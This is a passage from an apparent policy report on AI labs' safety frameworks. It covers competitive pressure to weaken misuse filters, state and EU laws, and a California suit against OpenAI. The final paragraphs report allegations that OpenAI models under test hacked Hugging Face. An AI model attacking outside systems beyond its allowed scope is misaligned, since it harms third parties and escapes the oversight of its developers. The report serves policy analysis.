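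Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models. Nine have filters that stop 90% of dangerous requests, and the tenth's filter stops 40%. If attackers choose a company at random, 15% of their requests succeed. If one of the nine relaxes its filter to stop 41%, just above the weakest company, the share rises to about 20%. If all nine do the same, each adds only about five percentage points, but together they raise the share to 59%, nearly four times the original figure.

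If every attacker knows which company is weakest and goes straight there, 60% of requests succeed whatever the other nine do. The clause is then harmless, and the strict filters are only a burden. Real attackers probably fall in between, since some shop around and others use the chatbot they already have. A company that looks only at its own contribution tends to underestimate what happens when the others follow.

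OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer keeps two companies from using each other's laxity as an excuse, since they cannot both be the more protective one. If the tenth company improved its filter to 90%, the other nine would have to tighten theirs again. Without the condition, each of the nine could justify a weak filter by citing the other eight. Even with the condition, every other company could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

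When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it also considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that judgement, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

### What the law adds

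Governments have begun to turn parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. Anthropic gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as examples. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

| Law | From when | Main duties of the largest developers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
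| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

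These laws mostly identify the models they cover by the computing power used in training. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal document, does not depend on a computing limit. Crossing the framework's High or Critical threshold therefore doesn't by itself create a new statutory duty. But OpenAI has published what it will do at those levels, and California law requires it to do so.

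Weeks later, in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cyber. OpenAI disputed the claim, which could have exposed it to millions of dollars in penalties (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A law like this makes vague wording in a framework more valuable to the company that wrote it. It may also encourage companies to promise less, since a public goal is safer for them than a firm commitment.

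The EU's approach partly avoids this problem because the duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on what a company has promised. The European Commission can request information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can also be far larger than California's. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Withdrawing a model would protect people from its public version but would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

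General laws may matter as much as the new ones. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

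The suit is about models that attacked an outside company during tests, so it concerns safeguards during development more than misuse by customers. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that he accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

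OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and fix the problem. The suit's allegations are still unproven, but if a court accepts them, a developer could be liable for unsafe testing even if no statute mentions capability thresholds. The developer's own finding that a model was dangerous could then become evidence that it knew the risk.
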